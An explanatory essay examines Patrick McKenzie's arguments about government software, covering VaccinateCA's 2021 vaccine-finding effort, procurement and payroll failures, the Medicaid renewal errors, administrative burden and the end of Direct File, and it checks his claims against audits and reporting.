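# Patrick McKenzie on AI, government technology and state capacity

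## Who McKenzie is and what VaccinateCA showed

Patrick McKenzie, known online as patio11, is an American software entrepreneur, essayist and podcast host who writes about the systems behind banking, business and government. He argues that American government often delivers services badly because of how it specifies, buys and supervises software, and because too few of its decision-makers understand software. Lately he has also asked how cheap AI will affect government offices. Much of his standing on government technology comes from about seven months in 2021, when he ran VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that called pharmacies to find out which ones had Covid-19 vaccine and published the answers online.

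McKenzie moved to Japan after college and worked for Japanese companies for six years. On nights and weekends he built Bingo Card Creator, which printed bingo cards for teachers. He recalled in *I'm Joining Stripe to Work on Atlas* (2016) that he knew almost nothing about marketing when he began and blogged about each lesson as he learned it. His second business, Appointment Reminder, phoned and texted the clients of dentists and similar practices. According to his *Thirty second self-intro*, he then spent six years at the payments company Stripe, left full-time work there in early 2023 and stayed on as an adviser. He writes Bits about Money, a newsletter on finance and technology with paying members, and hosts the podcast Complex Systems. He also discloses on his home page that he is a small angel investor, someone who puts personal money into young companies. Stripe sponsored one of the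 long interviews about VaccinateCA, and it produces Works in Progress, the magazine that published McKenzie's account, as a commenter pointed out in the MetaFilter thread *Saving lives with the world's least impressive inventory-tracking system* (2022). These ties are relevant when McKenzie urges government to work more closely with technology firms.

His argument uses two terms. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. If a city council votes to fill every pothole within a week, the number left after that week shows how much state capacity the city has. Procurement is the rules and steps a government follows to buy goods and services, including software. A county that wants a website for booking appointments writes down what the site must do, invites companies to bid, picks one and signs a contract. If the county forgot to ask for a feature, it has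 to pay extra for it or do without it.

### Why nobody could find the vaccine

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first two Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020. A month later, people in California were calling dozens of clinics and pharmacies before finding one that would vaccinate them. The state was reporting to the federal government that it had injected only 27 percent of the doses shipped to it, which ranked it 49th in the country. In *The story of VaccinateCA*, a 27,000-word essay that is the fullest account of the project, McKenzie (2022) blames the way the doses were distributed.

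The federal government allocated vials to states, states allocated them to counties, and counties allocated them to hospitals, clinics and community groups. Separately, the Veterans Administration shipped its own doses, Chicago got a supply directly from the federal government, and from 2 February the Federal Retail Pharmacy Program sent roughly half of all doses to pharmacy chains. Each channel had its own records, and nobody had a list that covered them all. A county official could see no doses in the county's spreadsheet and tell a caller there was no vaccine while the pharmacy across the street had some.

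Officials lost track of vaccine even within a single distribution channel. A shipping spreadsheet listed only one address for one of the University of California's hospital systems. It was a central warehouse that received vaccine along with saline and scalpels, then sent it on to the many places where the system treats patients. Officials therefore believed that clinics had no vaccine when they did.

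In San Bernardino County, a volunteer caller asked a Rite Aid pharmacist how to book a shot and was told to use the county's website. The caller knew the site well and had never seen a Rite Aid on it. All 13 Rite Aids in the county had vaccine, but none had received an appointment because the chain's data had never reached the county's system. The pharmacist swore, hung up and called the county. The problem was fixed about half an hour later, and McKenzie estimates that the call freed more than 500 doses.

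The 27 percent figure was too low, McKenzie tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Patrick McKenzie* (2024). People in a position to know later told him that California had been bad at counting as well as vaccinating, so fewer doses had sat idle than the official number implied, though the true share was still nowhere near 95 percent.

### Seventy volunteers and a telephone

On 14 January 2021 McKenzie, still living in Japan, suggested on Twitter that someone collect the information on one website, and offered to pay for the servers. Karl Yang took up the idea and invited about ten friends from the technology industry to a server on Discord, a chat program. They worked through the night. To see whether pharmacists would talk, McKenzie rang a Walgreens in San Francisco and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine. He was told no, and to try again in two weeks. On the first day of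 calling, more than 70 volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 sites with vaccine.

The method worked because pharmacists knew which vaccines they had in stock and whom their pharmacy would vaccinate. Callers asked about both and how to book, then typed the answers into a shared database that updated the website within minutes. Some chains played a recording that the pharmacist had no information about the vaccine, so VaccinateCA's script instructed callers to ignore it and press 4.

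California had about 6,000 pharmacies and one call-centre worker could reach about 100 pharmacists a day, so 60 workers could call every pharmacy daily, and the answers on VaccinateCA's site would be half a day old on average. Twenty workers could call them all every three days, with answers averaging a day and a half old. Volunteers alone could not keep up that pace. Within two weeks a company had lent VaccinateCA part of its call centre in Guadalajara, Mexico, and the first five agents there pushed the total past 500 calls a day.

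Google, meanwhile, had been trying to sign data agreements with organisations that ought to have known where the vaccine was, but hardly any did. One of VaccinateCA's coordinators worked at Google and tracked down the team responsible. On 2 March Google began directing searches to VaccinateCA's data. This took Google from 127 Californian sites with reliable information to about 5,000, by its own count. VaccinateCA's website never drew more than tens of thousands of visitors a day, so from then on most people who saw its data had never heard of VaccinateCA.

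Volunteers started on Oregon in early March, then moved on to the rest of the country. They looked for an official Facebook page for each of the 3,143 American counties, watched for announcements of pop-up clinics and retyped the details. Simon Willison, an engineer on the project, recorded the launch of the national site, Vaccinate The States, in his working notes at the time. By May the database held more than 75,000 locations.

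The federal government had chosen VaccineFinder, a project at Boston Children's Hospital, to become the official national site, Vaccines.gov. VaccinateCA asked for the federal list of pharmacies and their reported stock. In return, it offered to check the list against what pharmacists said and send back corrections, along with its own data on state and county doses. The two cooperated less closely than McKenzie wanted. He says the federal government got things from VaccinateCA that it did not otherwise have, but he doubts that much of the data reached Vaccines.gov and is deliberately vague about the rest. Marginal Revolution's *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022), an admiring post on an economics blog, calls the volunteers the US government's best source on where to find vaccine, which suggests a closer partnership than McKenzie describes. When President Biden announced Vaccines.gov on 4 May,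 the site left out the doses that had gone through states and counties, which McKenzie estimates were about half the national supply. It also left out some pharmacies that had joined the federal programme on condition that the government not publish their stock.

VaccinateCA cost about $1.2 million. McKenzie had told colleagues he could probably raise $8 million. Roughly half the spending went to about ten employees and the other half to call centres, though in a later interview he put the call centres nearer $400,000. By June most donors believed the shortage was over, and some redirected grants they had promised. The last $100,000 came from McKenzie's savings for his daughter's education. VaccinateCA let its staff go at the end of June, shut off its data feeds in early August and sent visitors to Vaccines.gov.

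### Counting the lives

McKenzie ran the project on the rule of thumb that, early in the campaign, one person died for every 10,000 dose-days of delay, where a dose-day is one dose waiting one day. A million doses left in freezers for a week make seven million dose-days, or 700 deaths. The same calculation shows why he cared so much about Google. If the 500 San Bernardino doses would otherwise have sat for another two weeks, the phone call that freed them saved 7,000 dose-days, or 0.7 lives.

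McKenzie's estimate for the whole effort applies that rule to a guessed number of dose-days. He believes the Google partnership alone sped up vaccination by "many millions of dose-days" but gives no specific count. He puts the total at many thousands of lives on his own site and at a few thousand in the notes to a 2024 podcast episode, *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. The "high four-figure number" that others sometimes repeat is Patel's. By McKenzie's rule, saving even 5,000 lives takes 50 million dose-days, the equivalent of injecting five million doses ten days sooner than they would have been.

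That would be a large effect for a list. CIDRAP's *Early US vaccine efforts may have prevented 140K COVID deaths* reports a model's estimate that vaccination prevented about 139,000 deaths in the United States up to 9 May 2021. California has about an eighth of the population, so its share would be around 17,000. VaccinateCA worked mainly on California until the spring, and 5,000 lives would be more than a quarter of the deaths prevented there. The comparison is rough, because doses given before 9 May went on preventing deaths afterwards, and VaccinateCA was passing data on other states to publishers before its national launch. It still suggests that VaccinateCA saved lives in the low thousands at most, and quite possibly only hundreds.

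Nobody knows how many people found a shot through VaccinateCA's data, because Google did not publish the number, or how many of them would have found one the next day anyway. Where vaccine was scarce, a better list changed who got a dose but not how soon doses were given. It saved dose-days only where vials were sitting idle. The rule also holds less well later in the rollout. The first doses went to the old, whose risk of dying was hundreds of times that of an 18-year-old, so a day's delay in January did far more harm than one in May, when the database was largest. Nearly every number in the story comes from McKenzie, and much of the commentary retells his essay. Zvi's *Key Mostly Outward-Facing Facts From the Story of VaccinateCA*, for example, retells an advance draft.

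### What McKenzie concludes

The lessons McKenzie draws do not depend on the death toll. He blames incentives more than individuals. He told Patel that counties, governors and two presidential administrations each had a narrow role and assumed somebody else was handling the rest. The risk of blame made this worse, because officials who published a map would answer for every pensioner a wrong entry sent across town for nothing, but would not be held responsible if they published nothing. In the project's first days, a person working on distribution emailed McKenzie with almost exactly that worry. He replied that it was a good argument against publishing a wrong map but a poor one against publishing any map. Five days later the person wrote back, impressed, and offered to help.

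He says the federal government's caution dates from 2013, when healthcare.gov, the insurance website at the centre of President Obama's health reform, failed at launch. In his account, officials in Washington concluded that a website can ruin a president, so they preferred to endorse an outside partner. His explanation for the missing state doses is weaker. He suggests that governors did not want the president to take credit for their work, but he calls this a theory and attributes it to an unnamed person with more experience of Washington.

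Some of the delay came from rules about who could get a dose, which better information could not fix. Governor Gavin Newsom of California warned in December 2020 that anyone who helped people skip the line would lose their licence, and some pharmacies then threw away leftover doses at closing time. Many counties also refused patients who had found a dose but could not prove that they lived in the right area. Officials feared that richer people with cars would drive to poorer districts and take the doses meant for residents, and McKenzie grants that many did drive the length of the state for a shot. He objects that the rule also turned away the poorer residents it was supposed to protect, who often lacked papers with a current address. He also argues that letting people move to a shorter queue shortens the longer one for everyone left in it. That argument is sound where doses are going unused,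 but much weaker where every dose already has a taker. McKenzie also calls the policy redlining, a deliberate way of rationing by race, though his evidence of intent comes partly from meetings that he does not identify.

McKenzie describes how VaccinateCA built legitimacy step by step, and the public was lucky that its members knew how. The group had no legal existence, so it could not get a formal answer from the state. It collected friendly press coverage, used that to win over Google, and used Google's endorsement to approach the federal project. It took some steps out of order. A donor would give only to a registered charity, and the tax authority would hurry an application only if a donor was waiting, so McKenzie got a conditional pledge from the donor and showed it to the tax authority. The tax authority approved the application in just over three weeks instead of the usual three to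 six months.

Nobody used the capability that already existed, which McKenzie calls "a titanic gap in state capacity". Speaking to Alethios in *Patrick McKenzie* (2025), he listed the National Guard, which a governor can order to pick up telephones; commercial call centres, for which the job was almost too small; and technology companies. He says one large software firm, which he did not name, had drawn up much the same plan, but it never got past middle management. Many such firms had told staff to stay out of the news after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, and he thinks a direct request from the president would have changed their minds.

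### Could an agency have done it?

A government could very probably have done the calling itself. The phone numbers were public, and a contract for twenty call-centre agents is small. Officials gave union rules as one reason for not using volunteers directly, but those rules do not explain why no government hired a call centre. California sent its National Guard to run large vaccination sites, so it could evidently find people for work it had identified. McKenzie told Alethios that the governor's office, the Guard or the federal government's own digital team could have run the project, and nothing in the record contradicts him.

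It is harder to infer from this what a permanent agency could do in an ordinary year. A vaccine list is about the easiest kind of public software to build, because every visitor sees the same thing and the site doesn't need to know who they are. Healthcare.gov had to exchange records with the tax and social security agencies for each user. McKenzie uses this difference to argue that officials were wrong to fear a second healthcare.gov. He is right, but the difference also means that the list's success is little evidence of how well a project as complex as healthcare.gov would go.

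VaccinateCA could also choose its duties. It had no confidentiality agreements with pharmacies and no legislature to answer to. A federal agency may need an act of Congress to stop doing something, as the volunteer Dave Kasten reminds McKenzie. VaccinateCA could change its software in minutes, while by McKenzie's account the federal contractor needed two weeks to add map coordinates to a file. Its engineers worked into the night after their day jobs or had been released by their employers for a few months, and McKenzie flew to California partly because keeping both Japanese and Californian hours was wrecking his health. No agency can staff a service that way for ten years. Volunteers in other states tried the same thing with mixed results, but people write about VaccinateCA, the one that reached Google.

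Readers tend to remember that VaccinateCA cost $1.2 million, while My Turn, California's official vaccine site, cost more than $50 million in 2021. That comparison is not quite fair either, because the state wanted My Turn to book appointments and coordinate more than 60 distribution systems. By April, My Turn accounted for about a quarter of new daily appointments. But it was late, and at first it could not show which appointments were free. Several counties refused to use it because they had bought their own booking sites and had never asked their contractors to make those sites work with My Turn.

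## Why government software costs so much and often fails

The contracts for California's booking sites left out data sharing but included many other requirements. McKenzie's explanation of bad government software begins with such lists of requirements, which a system must meet by contract or by law. He developed much of this explanation in conversation with two people who have fixed such systems from the inside. Mikey Dickerson led the rescue of healthcare.gov and founded the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists. Luke Farrell left Google to join that team and later advised the White House on technology.

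### How one sentence becomes 400 pages

In *Understanding government procurement, with Luke Farrell*, McKenzie gives the example of a contract that requires a website to be secure. In government, "secure" means complying with a federal information-security law, FISMA, and with standards that, by his account, fill a 400-page PDF. Some of these standards even prescribe how to make backups. If no product on the market makes them that way, the government pays engineers to write one that does. Another common clause requires compliance with every federal, state and local law. It takes a minute to type, but hardly anyone could list the laws it covers. McKenzie thinks most of this began as a reasonable response to past graft and waste.

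Nothing later in the process shortens the list of requirements. In *Fixing government technology, with Mikey Dickerson*, Dickerson imagines a committee of 70 people designing a car. Somebody wants a winch, which hardly any driver will use but which adds 25% to the price. Toyota would leave it out, but a government contractor who charges costs plus a fee earns more by including it. McKenzie adds that a bidder who pointed out the expense would anger his own employer by shrinking the deal, and it wouldn't help to tell the government official, whose job is to find a vendor who meets the specification.

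McKenzie says government contracts also put 90 percent of the work before launch, while software companies expect to do 90 percent of it afterward, once they can see what users do. The agency therefore has to guess what people need before anyone has tried the software. In agile development, a team avoids this by releasing a small working version early and revising it as people use it. McKenzie says some contracts now require agile development but define it as the old method of doing most of the work before launch.

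### Pay rules nobody has written down

McKenzie's favourite example is public payroll, and he used to keep a folder of payroll disasters. In *Payroll, pins, and punch cards*, an April 2026 episode, he describes how they start. The government tells a vendor to implement all its pay rules. The vendor asks for the rules, and the government truthfully answers that no document lists them. They are scattered across decades of union contracts, side letters amending those contracts, statutes and office habit. He says, with little exaggeration, that a side letter from 1972 settles what a city worker in Chicago earns on Good Friday. Even if the vendor finds the letter, the department may have been doing something else for years, and senior people will be furious if the new system follows the letter.

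McKenzie also argues that some people who know the rules don't want them written down. His example is pension spiking in California, where some pensions depend on average pay over the last three years of work. Employees take extra overtime and temporary promotions in those years, and colleagues help them because they expect the same favour later. He calls this fraud against the public. But collecting the resulting pension is legal where the formula counts such pay, and he names no payroll project that failed because staff hid a practice like this.

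Canada's Phoenix system, launched in 2016 to pay federal employees, supports the simpler part of his argument. In his notes to the episode, McKenzie puts its cost at 4.34 billion Canadian dollars over a decade, with 233,000 transactions still in the backlog in early 2026 and 1,800 people working full time to clear it. He also cites the Auditor General's 2017 finding that a quarter of outstanding pay requests concerned acting pay, the extra money for temporarily filling a higher post. The Auditor General's office counted more than 80,000 pay rules behind Phoenix, which suggests that most of the rules can be listed.

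The Auditor General's second report, in 2018, blamed management. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that building Phoenix would cost 274 million dollars, against an approved budget of 155 million. The executives in charge removed functions, including one for retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. They also cancelled a pilot and went live without testing the whole system. The government had meanwhile cut about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs and moved the work to a new centre with about 550 staff. This complicates Dickerson's story of the winch, because here shortening the list made matters worse. The government dropped software functions but kept the pay rules that needed them.

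Queensland's health department had a similar disaster in 2010, when a new payroll system underpaid nurses and doctors or did not pay them at all. IBM's original contract was worth about 6 million Australian dollars, but the state later estimated the full cost at 1.2 billion over eight years. Complexity was clearly part of the trouble, since the department's pay rules produced some 24,000 combinations of pay. But the official inquiry, which reported in 2013, blamed unwarranted urgency and careless officials, who defined the job hastily, governed the project badly and did not hold IBM to its obligations. The officials also launched the system even though testers had found serious defects.

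Both cases also count against the claim about hidden favours. McKenzie says that in all the post-mortems he has read, the complaint was underpayment, and he takes this as a sign that the vendor was never told about generous unwritten rules. Yet Phoenix had more than 520 million Canadian dollars in unresolved errors by mid-2017, with overpayments and underpayments each above 200 million, and Queensland overpaid its staff by around 100 million Australian dollars. Bad data and untested software explain both kinds of error, while missing rules would explain only the underpayments.

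### Few bidders

A long list of requirements also reduces the number of companies willing to bid. McKenzie learned this when Hawaii wanted software to remind a group of people about appointments, which was roughly what his company sold. He spent several weeks on a bid of $30,000 a year and lost to someone who offered $15,000. The next year the state audited him, convinced that he was a government contractor hiding his income, though he had earned only $180 in Hawaii.

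He tells the story to explain why large contractors get the work and nimble firms stay away, since the rules for a $30,000 system are much the same as those for a $100 million one. The story only partly supports this explanation, because a cheaper bidder won, so the rules had not driven everyone away. McKenzie doubts, though, that anyone can comply with them all for $15,000. He also admits that one reason to bid low is the hope of raising the price in later years, when the customer will find it too much trouble to switch.

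The barrier is easier to see on big contracts. Farrell says a state buying a system to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, may require bidders to have built one before. Hiring the firm that built the last system also protects officials from blame. KFF Health News found in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems* (2024) that 25 states had given such contracts to the consultancy Deloitte. McKenzie argues that a market can become this concentrated without collusion, because each buyer makes the safe choice.

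Hiring a vendor that seems safe does not always get a government the benefit of that vendor's experience. Rhode Island hired Deloitte for its benefits system. After the system's botched launch in 2016, a state audit concluded that Deloitte had made too little use of what it had learned elsewhere.

### Two lines of code

Once a vendor has the contract, somebody in government has to judge its work. During the vaccine project, McKenzie asked a federal contractor to add latitude and longitude to a file of vaccination sites. The contractor already had the coordinates, because it was using them to draw a map. It said it would need a change order (a paid amendment to the contract) and six weeks, though McKenzie has elsewhere put the delay at two weeks. He thought the job was two lines of code. VaccinateCA published the coordinates itself and told everyone who used the file where to find them.

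A new column can break other people's programs, so some testing was reasonable, but an engineer on the government's side could have said how much was needed. Farrell says contractors quoted hundreds of billable hours for changes his team could make in minutes, though he doesn't list those changes. According to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions and Take Years To Fix*, Kentucky paid $522,455 for a change that took more than 3,500 hours, after a fault in its Deloitte-run system had blocked a woman's application. That is about $150 an hour, an ordinary rate for a consultant, so the state needed someone who could read the code to challenge the number of hours.

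Florida asked Deloitte for an estimate for rewriting the notices that tell people their Medicaid is ending. Deloitte estimated 28,000 hours, more than twice what the state sets aside for changes in a year, and later estimated 12,000 hours for a smaller version of the job. In Tennessee, the ceiling on change orders rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state says this paid for modernisation and new federal requirements, and that it does not pay vendors to fix their own errors. Deloitte also says it repairs defects without charge. Whether a state pays for a fix therefore depends on what counts as a defect, and Florida and Deloitte disagreed about that in a Florida courtroom.

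### What officials get punished for

McKenzie calls his typical programme administrator Bob. Bob wants the programme to work and resents people who think otherwise. But his working life does not improve if the new system succeeds, and he may get a call from a legislator if he breaks a procurement rule. Dickerson describes the federal civil service in much the same way. An unusual project that fails can end a career, but nobody's career suffers when a three-year project is still running in its twelfth year. The people who run agencies have spent 15 to 30 years avoiding that kind of attention, so they are the wrong people to pitch a risky idea to.

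McKenzie says the failure of healthcare.gov reinforced the view among officials in Washington that they should leave both the technical risk and the blame with contractors. That was an odd lesson to draw, because contractors had built healthcare.gov and the president still took the blame. Dickerson agrees that this reading is probably the dominant one, but he has also met people who concluded that projects should be smaller.

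Federal funding for Medicaid systems gives states another reason not to haggle. The federal government covers 90 percent of the cost of building a system and 75 percent of the cost of running it. State officials have to do the negotiating, but if they talk a vendor down by $10 million on construction, the state saves only $1 million.

Wanting to hold a vendor to account is not enough by itself, as Colorado found. In 2020 an audit found errors in 67 percent of the notices it sampled from the state's Deloitte-run system. The state's top Medicaid official told legislators that she had to hold the vendor to account, and Deloitte credited the state with $5 million. Three years later another audit found problems in 90 percent of the notices it sampled.

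### The Medicaid renewal error

Farrell's main example is a mistake that caused hundreds of thousands of people to lose their health insurance. During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone on Medicaid. When that ended in spring 2023, states had to check the eligibility of around 90 million people. Federal rules required them to start with data they already had, such as wage records, and to automatically renew anyone who clearly qualified, without sending them a form.

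Children qualify at higher family incomes than adults. In most states the limit for adults is at or below 133 percent of the federal poverty level, and the median limit for children is 255 percent. If wage records put a family at 200 percent, the child still qualifies, so the state should renew the child's coverage at once and send a form about the parent. Many states' software instead processed the household as a unit. When the parent's case was unresolved, it sent a form covering everybody and, if the form did not come back, cut off the whole family. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, told states in *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) that this broke the law, and ordered them to restore the lost coverage.

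Farrell tells McKenzie that the error spread across 29 states and that more than 500,000 children lost coverage. In *The Means-Testing Industrial Complex*, he puts the number at nearly 500,000 children. He is right about the states. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported 30, including the District of Columbia. But the number of children was lower than he says, perhaps much lower. CMS's early estimate of nearly 500,000 was for "children and other individuals". GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress, later put the number at about 420,000 children and adults, all of whom had their coverage back by January 2024. Lieb (2023), in *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*, reported that children made up about 41,000 of the 70,000 people affected in New York and none of the 4,800 in Massachusetts.

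Farrell then says that the error "presumably" came from one original code base that a vendor copied from state to state, charging each one in full. McKenzie answers, "Full price. Twenty-nine times." There is some evidence of copying, since Tennessee's system, under an $823 million contract, used components from Georgia's. McKenzie also recalls that customers of a software consultancy where he worked paid for the rewrite every time, though he jokes that a salesman would have called it a discount for configuring existing software.

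However, one vendor cannot account for all 29 states. Deloitte, by far the largest, had contracts in 25. Those included Texas and Florida, which both told CMS that they assessed each person's eligibility separately, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). (Texas had other faults, which wrongly removed about 100,000 people.) Those two were not among the 29, so at least six of the 29 must have used someone else's system. Nobody has shown what any state paid for code that another state had already bought.

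States could also have made the same mistake separately, by misreading the same rule. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood federal guidance to require a check on each person, and had programmed their system accordingly. Kate McEvoy, who heads the association of state Medicaid directors, wrote in *NAMD responds to ex parte issue* that some states chose the household method because people on Medicaid had asked for fewer forms. She added that some had worked with CMS to certify their systems without the requirement coming up. The directors have an interest in saying so, but GAO also found that CMS had missed long-standing violations.

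"Full price, twenty-nine times" is therefore a guess about one vendor. The failure of supervision is much better established. Farrell's team visited state capitals and charted how many people dropped out at each step of a renewal. The charts amazed state directors, who had never seen their own programmes that way. Repairs were also slow. New York had staff review cases by hand while it waited months for contractors to change the software. Deloitte says it makes fixes state by state because the systems are custom-built, so even where two states share code, a repair in one may not reach the other.

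### Engineers, smaller contracts and fewer rules

Farrell's first remedy, which has the best evidence behind it, is for governments to employ engineers, designers and product managers. His team of six worked with eight states during the renewals. Together with policy staff and programmers in the same room, they read the rules as the software actually applied them and found errors such as multiplying quarterly income by 12 to get an annual figure. Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* summarises a peer-reviewed study of four of the states, which found that automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and denials over paperwork fell by 8.3 points compared with other states.

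Farrell co-wrote that study and leads the team it evaluates, and lagging states had the most room to improve. Still, an effect that large, often within a month, is hard to attribute to chance. It shows that a few engineers can repair an existing system when senior officials want their help. Dickerson warns that outsiders achieve nothing at an agency that has not asked for them, and McKenzie agrees enthusiastically.

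Smaller contracts would let more firms compete. Farrell suggests hiring one vendor for the website and another for the eligibility rules, or having CMS write open-source eligibility software that any state could use for free. If the work were split, somebody in government would have to make the pieces fit together, which nobody did for California's booking sites. Farrell therefore says the state would have to become more capable first.

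Agile development would have helped both payroll projects, because a pilot with one department exposes errors while they affect only a few hundred people. Farrell cites the tax agency's Direct File, a free filing tool that started with simple returns, as an example of this approach working. McKenzie would like to go further and build a small new system that does one thing well, without taking on the old system's 15,000 pages of requirements, and move users across gradually. Dickerson says he has never seen this succeed. In his experience, the new system launches with perhaps 40 percent of its features, the old one never goes away, and clerks end up with a monitor for each.

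McKenzie wants rules repealed but considers it unlikely. He expects a chance to rewrite procurement law about once in 20 years, and fears that legislators would use it to add 15,000 pages to the existing 60,000. He also says, in an off-the-cuff estimate, that 12 engineers could build a government payroll system in six weeks if public pay worked like private pay. The pay rules themselves are the obstacle there, more than procurement law. Unions won many of them in bargaining, so a government that wanted simpler software would have to negotiate for simpler rules, and probably give its workers something in return.

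## How agencies handle applications, eligibility and fraud

Farrell's team found the Medicaid renewal error by charting where people dropped out of the process. McKenzie thinks few agencies do this because they still manage programmes as they did when they worked on paper. In a 1950 benefits office, a front desk passed applications to a floor of clerks, and a manager could judge the backlog by how many inches of paper were waiting. McKenzie argues to Farrell that offices lost even this rough measure when they moved to computers, because the paper disappeared and nobody used the software to get a better one. Farrell adds that federal rules require states to offer an online Medicaid application, but that a state can comply even if no applicant ever gets through it.

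### Where applicants drop out

Suppose 1,000 people who qualify for a benefit start an application. Of these, 900 answer all the questions, 500 upload the right documents, and the agency approves 450. If the agency looks only at complete applications, it sees a 90 percent approval rate and thinks the process works well. A drop-out chart shows all four numbers, usually as arrows whose width matches the number of people. The widest arrow leading out is the 400 who left at the document step, so the agency knows which page to fix.

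McKenzie got stuck at this kind of step himself when he moved back to the United States after 20 years in Japan and applied for family health insurance on the public exchange. His wife is not American, but the website listed her as a citizen and required proof of citizenship. He uploaded her green card, which proves lawful permanent residence, hoping that a human would sort it out. A week later a reviewer replied that a green card does not prove citizenship. When prompted by the site, he then confirmed that she was a lawful permanent resident, and 48 hours later he received an automated email requesting her green card.

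McKenzie found this funny because he deals with such systems for a living. Someone else might have given up, and the exchange would probably have recorded them as never having sent the right papers. Farrell called such experiences "modal", meaning the most common kind. When McKenzie asked whether he had data, Farrell said he did not, because the systems don't record them.

The food-aid programme SNAP, once known as food stamps, shows how application forms get so long. In *Decisions Nobody Made, policy edition, with Dave Guarino*, McKenzie asks why a California application had more than 200 questions. Guarino, who built a simpler way to apply there, says the programme began with the aim of helping people who didn't have enough money for food. But officials need a definition of "enough money" that does not depend on a clerk's whim, so the form asks about savings and about income for the last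 30 days and the next 30. Congress then wanted to reward work and to exclude most, but not all, college students, and each rule added more questions.

McKenzie says that in a well-run company somebody would refuse to release such a form. Guarino replies that nobody in government has that job. The vendor copies the paper form, the form's designers check it against federal regulations, and the people who interpret those regulations answer to Congress. Guarino thinks the biggest cause is that lawmakers rarely learn what happens to applicants.

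### Saving money without a vote

According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan coined the term "administrative burden". It means the time, paperwork and confusion it takes a person to use a public service. McKenzie points out that this burden also limits spending. Suppose 100,000 families qualify for a benefit of $3,000 a year. If 80 percent of them finish the application, the program costs $240 million a year. If a harder form lowers that to 60 percent, it costs $180 million. To save the same $60 million openly, legislators would have to cut each family's benefit by a quarter.

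Farrell describes this rationing by friction as a knob that policymakers turn when they don't want to say whom they are excluding. McKenzie more cautiously suggests that it may happen without anyone deciding on it. Guarino's history of the SNAP form fits McKenzie's version better, and neither McKenzie nor Farrell names a legislature that lengthened a form to save money. Still, a legislature that saves money because a form is long has little reason to shorten it.

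Friction also excludes the wrong people. McKenzie says benefits go to those who know the system or have a charity to guide them through it. Means testing, which limits a benefit to people whose income or assets fall below a threshold, makes this worse. In an example from Jennifer Pahlka's book *Recoding America*, an elderly person with $67 in the bank can fail a $2,000 asset limit because she has paid for her burial plot, which counts as real estate. Others don't apply out of pride. When McKenzie was a child, his parents argued over a form that would have let him go on a $10 school trip for free, because it was the form for cheap lunches and one of them felt signing it meant they had failed.

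Farrell proposes making more benefits universal, as many states have done with school meals. McKenzie suggests a cheaper fix for income checks. A rideshare driver is legally a small business and has to calculate their profit every month. The state could let drivers link their app and count 70 percent of their revenue as profit, unless they can show that their profit was lower.

### Direct File

Farrell tells McKenzie that Direct File, the free tax-filing tool he holds up as a model, had a net promoter score of 92 percent. Thomson Reuters reported that the actual score was +80, and that 94 percent of surveyed users in 2025 rated the tool excellent or above average. A net promoter score is the share of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the share who would not, so it runs from −100 to +100 and is not a percentage of satisfied users.

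Both figures leave out the people who gave up. TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports that 751,000 people registered that year and 59 percent of them filed no return through the tool. Some lived in states that did not take part, some had income the tool could not handle, and a few met technical faults. The IRS did not survey them, so nobody knows how many left for each reason. Even the team behind Farrell's model service did not find out why most of its users dropped out.

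McKenzie uses Direct File to explain why simple services face political opposition. He says groups on the left often resist a service that works for 98 percent of people because they fear it will weaken the will to help the rest. They argue that every agency would then fail the same people, those with complicated lives, and McKenzie takes this argument seriously. Farrell replies that automating easy cases lets a caseworker spend an hour on a hard one instead of five minutes. On the right, McKenzie says, Americans for Tax Reform fears that once most people find filing easy, the tax burden on small businesses will grow without limit.

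McKenzie names no group on the left that opposed Direct File, so only the second half of his account bears on why it ended. He also plays down lobbying, calling the roughly $6 million a year that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, spends on it a rounding error. Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, puts much more weight on the tax-preparation industry. Its two top firms spent more than $7 million on lobbying in the year Direct File ended, and Sam Corcos, an official from the cost-cutting team DOGE, ordered the shutdown after meeting industry representatives. Online passport renewal, which no powerful industry opposes, survived. Moynihan openly supports Direct File, but the difference between the two programs' fates is hard for McKenzie to explain. Even a small lobbying budget can be enough if it gets a firm a meeting with the right official.

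Some opponents also object to the tax collector preparing people's returns at all. Marchand (2026), in *This Tax Day, Direct File Should Stay Dead*, calls the programme invasive. Opponents object to the cost as well. The Treasury told Congress that Direct File handled less than 0.5 percent of returns and cost at least $41 million, which the National Taxpayers Union works out as $138 per accepted return. TIGTA put the cost at $16.2 million up to May 2025, or about $55 a return, but that excludes support staff and identity checks. Moynihan, in *What the death of Direct File tells us about state capacity*, replies that the average American spends about $290 and 13 hours on filing. Direct File took only fairly simple returns, so its users would probably have paid less than $290 elsewhere. But its cost per return would have fallen as more people used it.

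The Treasury announced in October 2025 that the IRS would suspend Direct File, and in November 2026 Moynihan was still arguing for its return.

### What an income check should cost

Farrell would also like the government to take over the income checks it now buys from Equifax. Employers dislike answering calls from banks about what their staff earn, so Equifax offered to answer for them for free if they handed over their payroll data. It then charges lenders and benefit agencies for each lookup. Farrell says the federal government pays about $4 a time, while states pay up to $15 for the same information. If someone loses a job and applies for three benefits, agencies may pay for three lookups.

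McKenzie defends part of the price of a lookup. It saves an applicant from asking an employer for a letter and saves the agency from reading pay stubs. Each state also has its own long set of rules, and a vendor has to pay people to follow them, so the same lookup can cost more to supply in one state than in another. Farrell accepts that government customers cost more to serve, but he says that Equifax quadrupled its prices in six years and that compliance costs did not rise that much.

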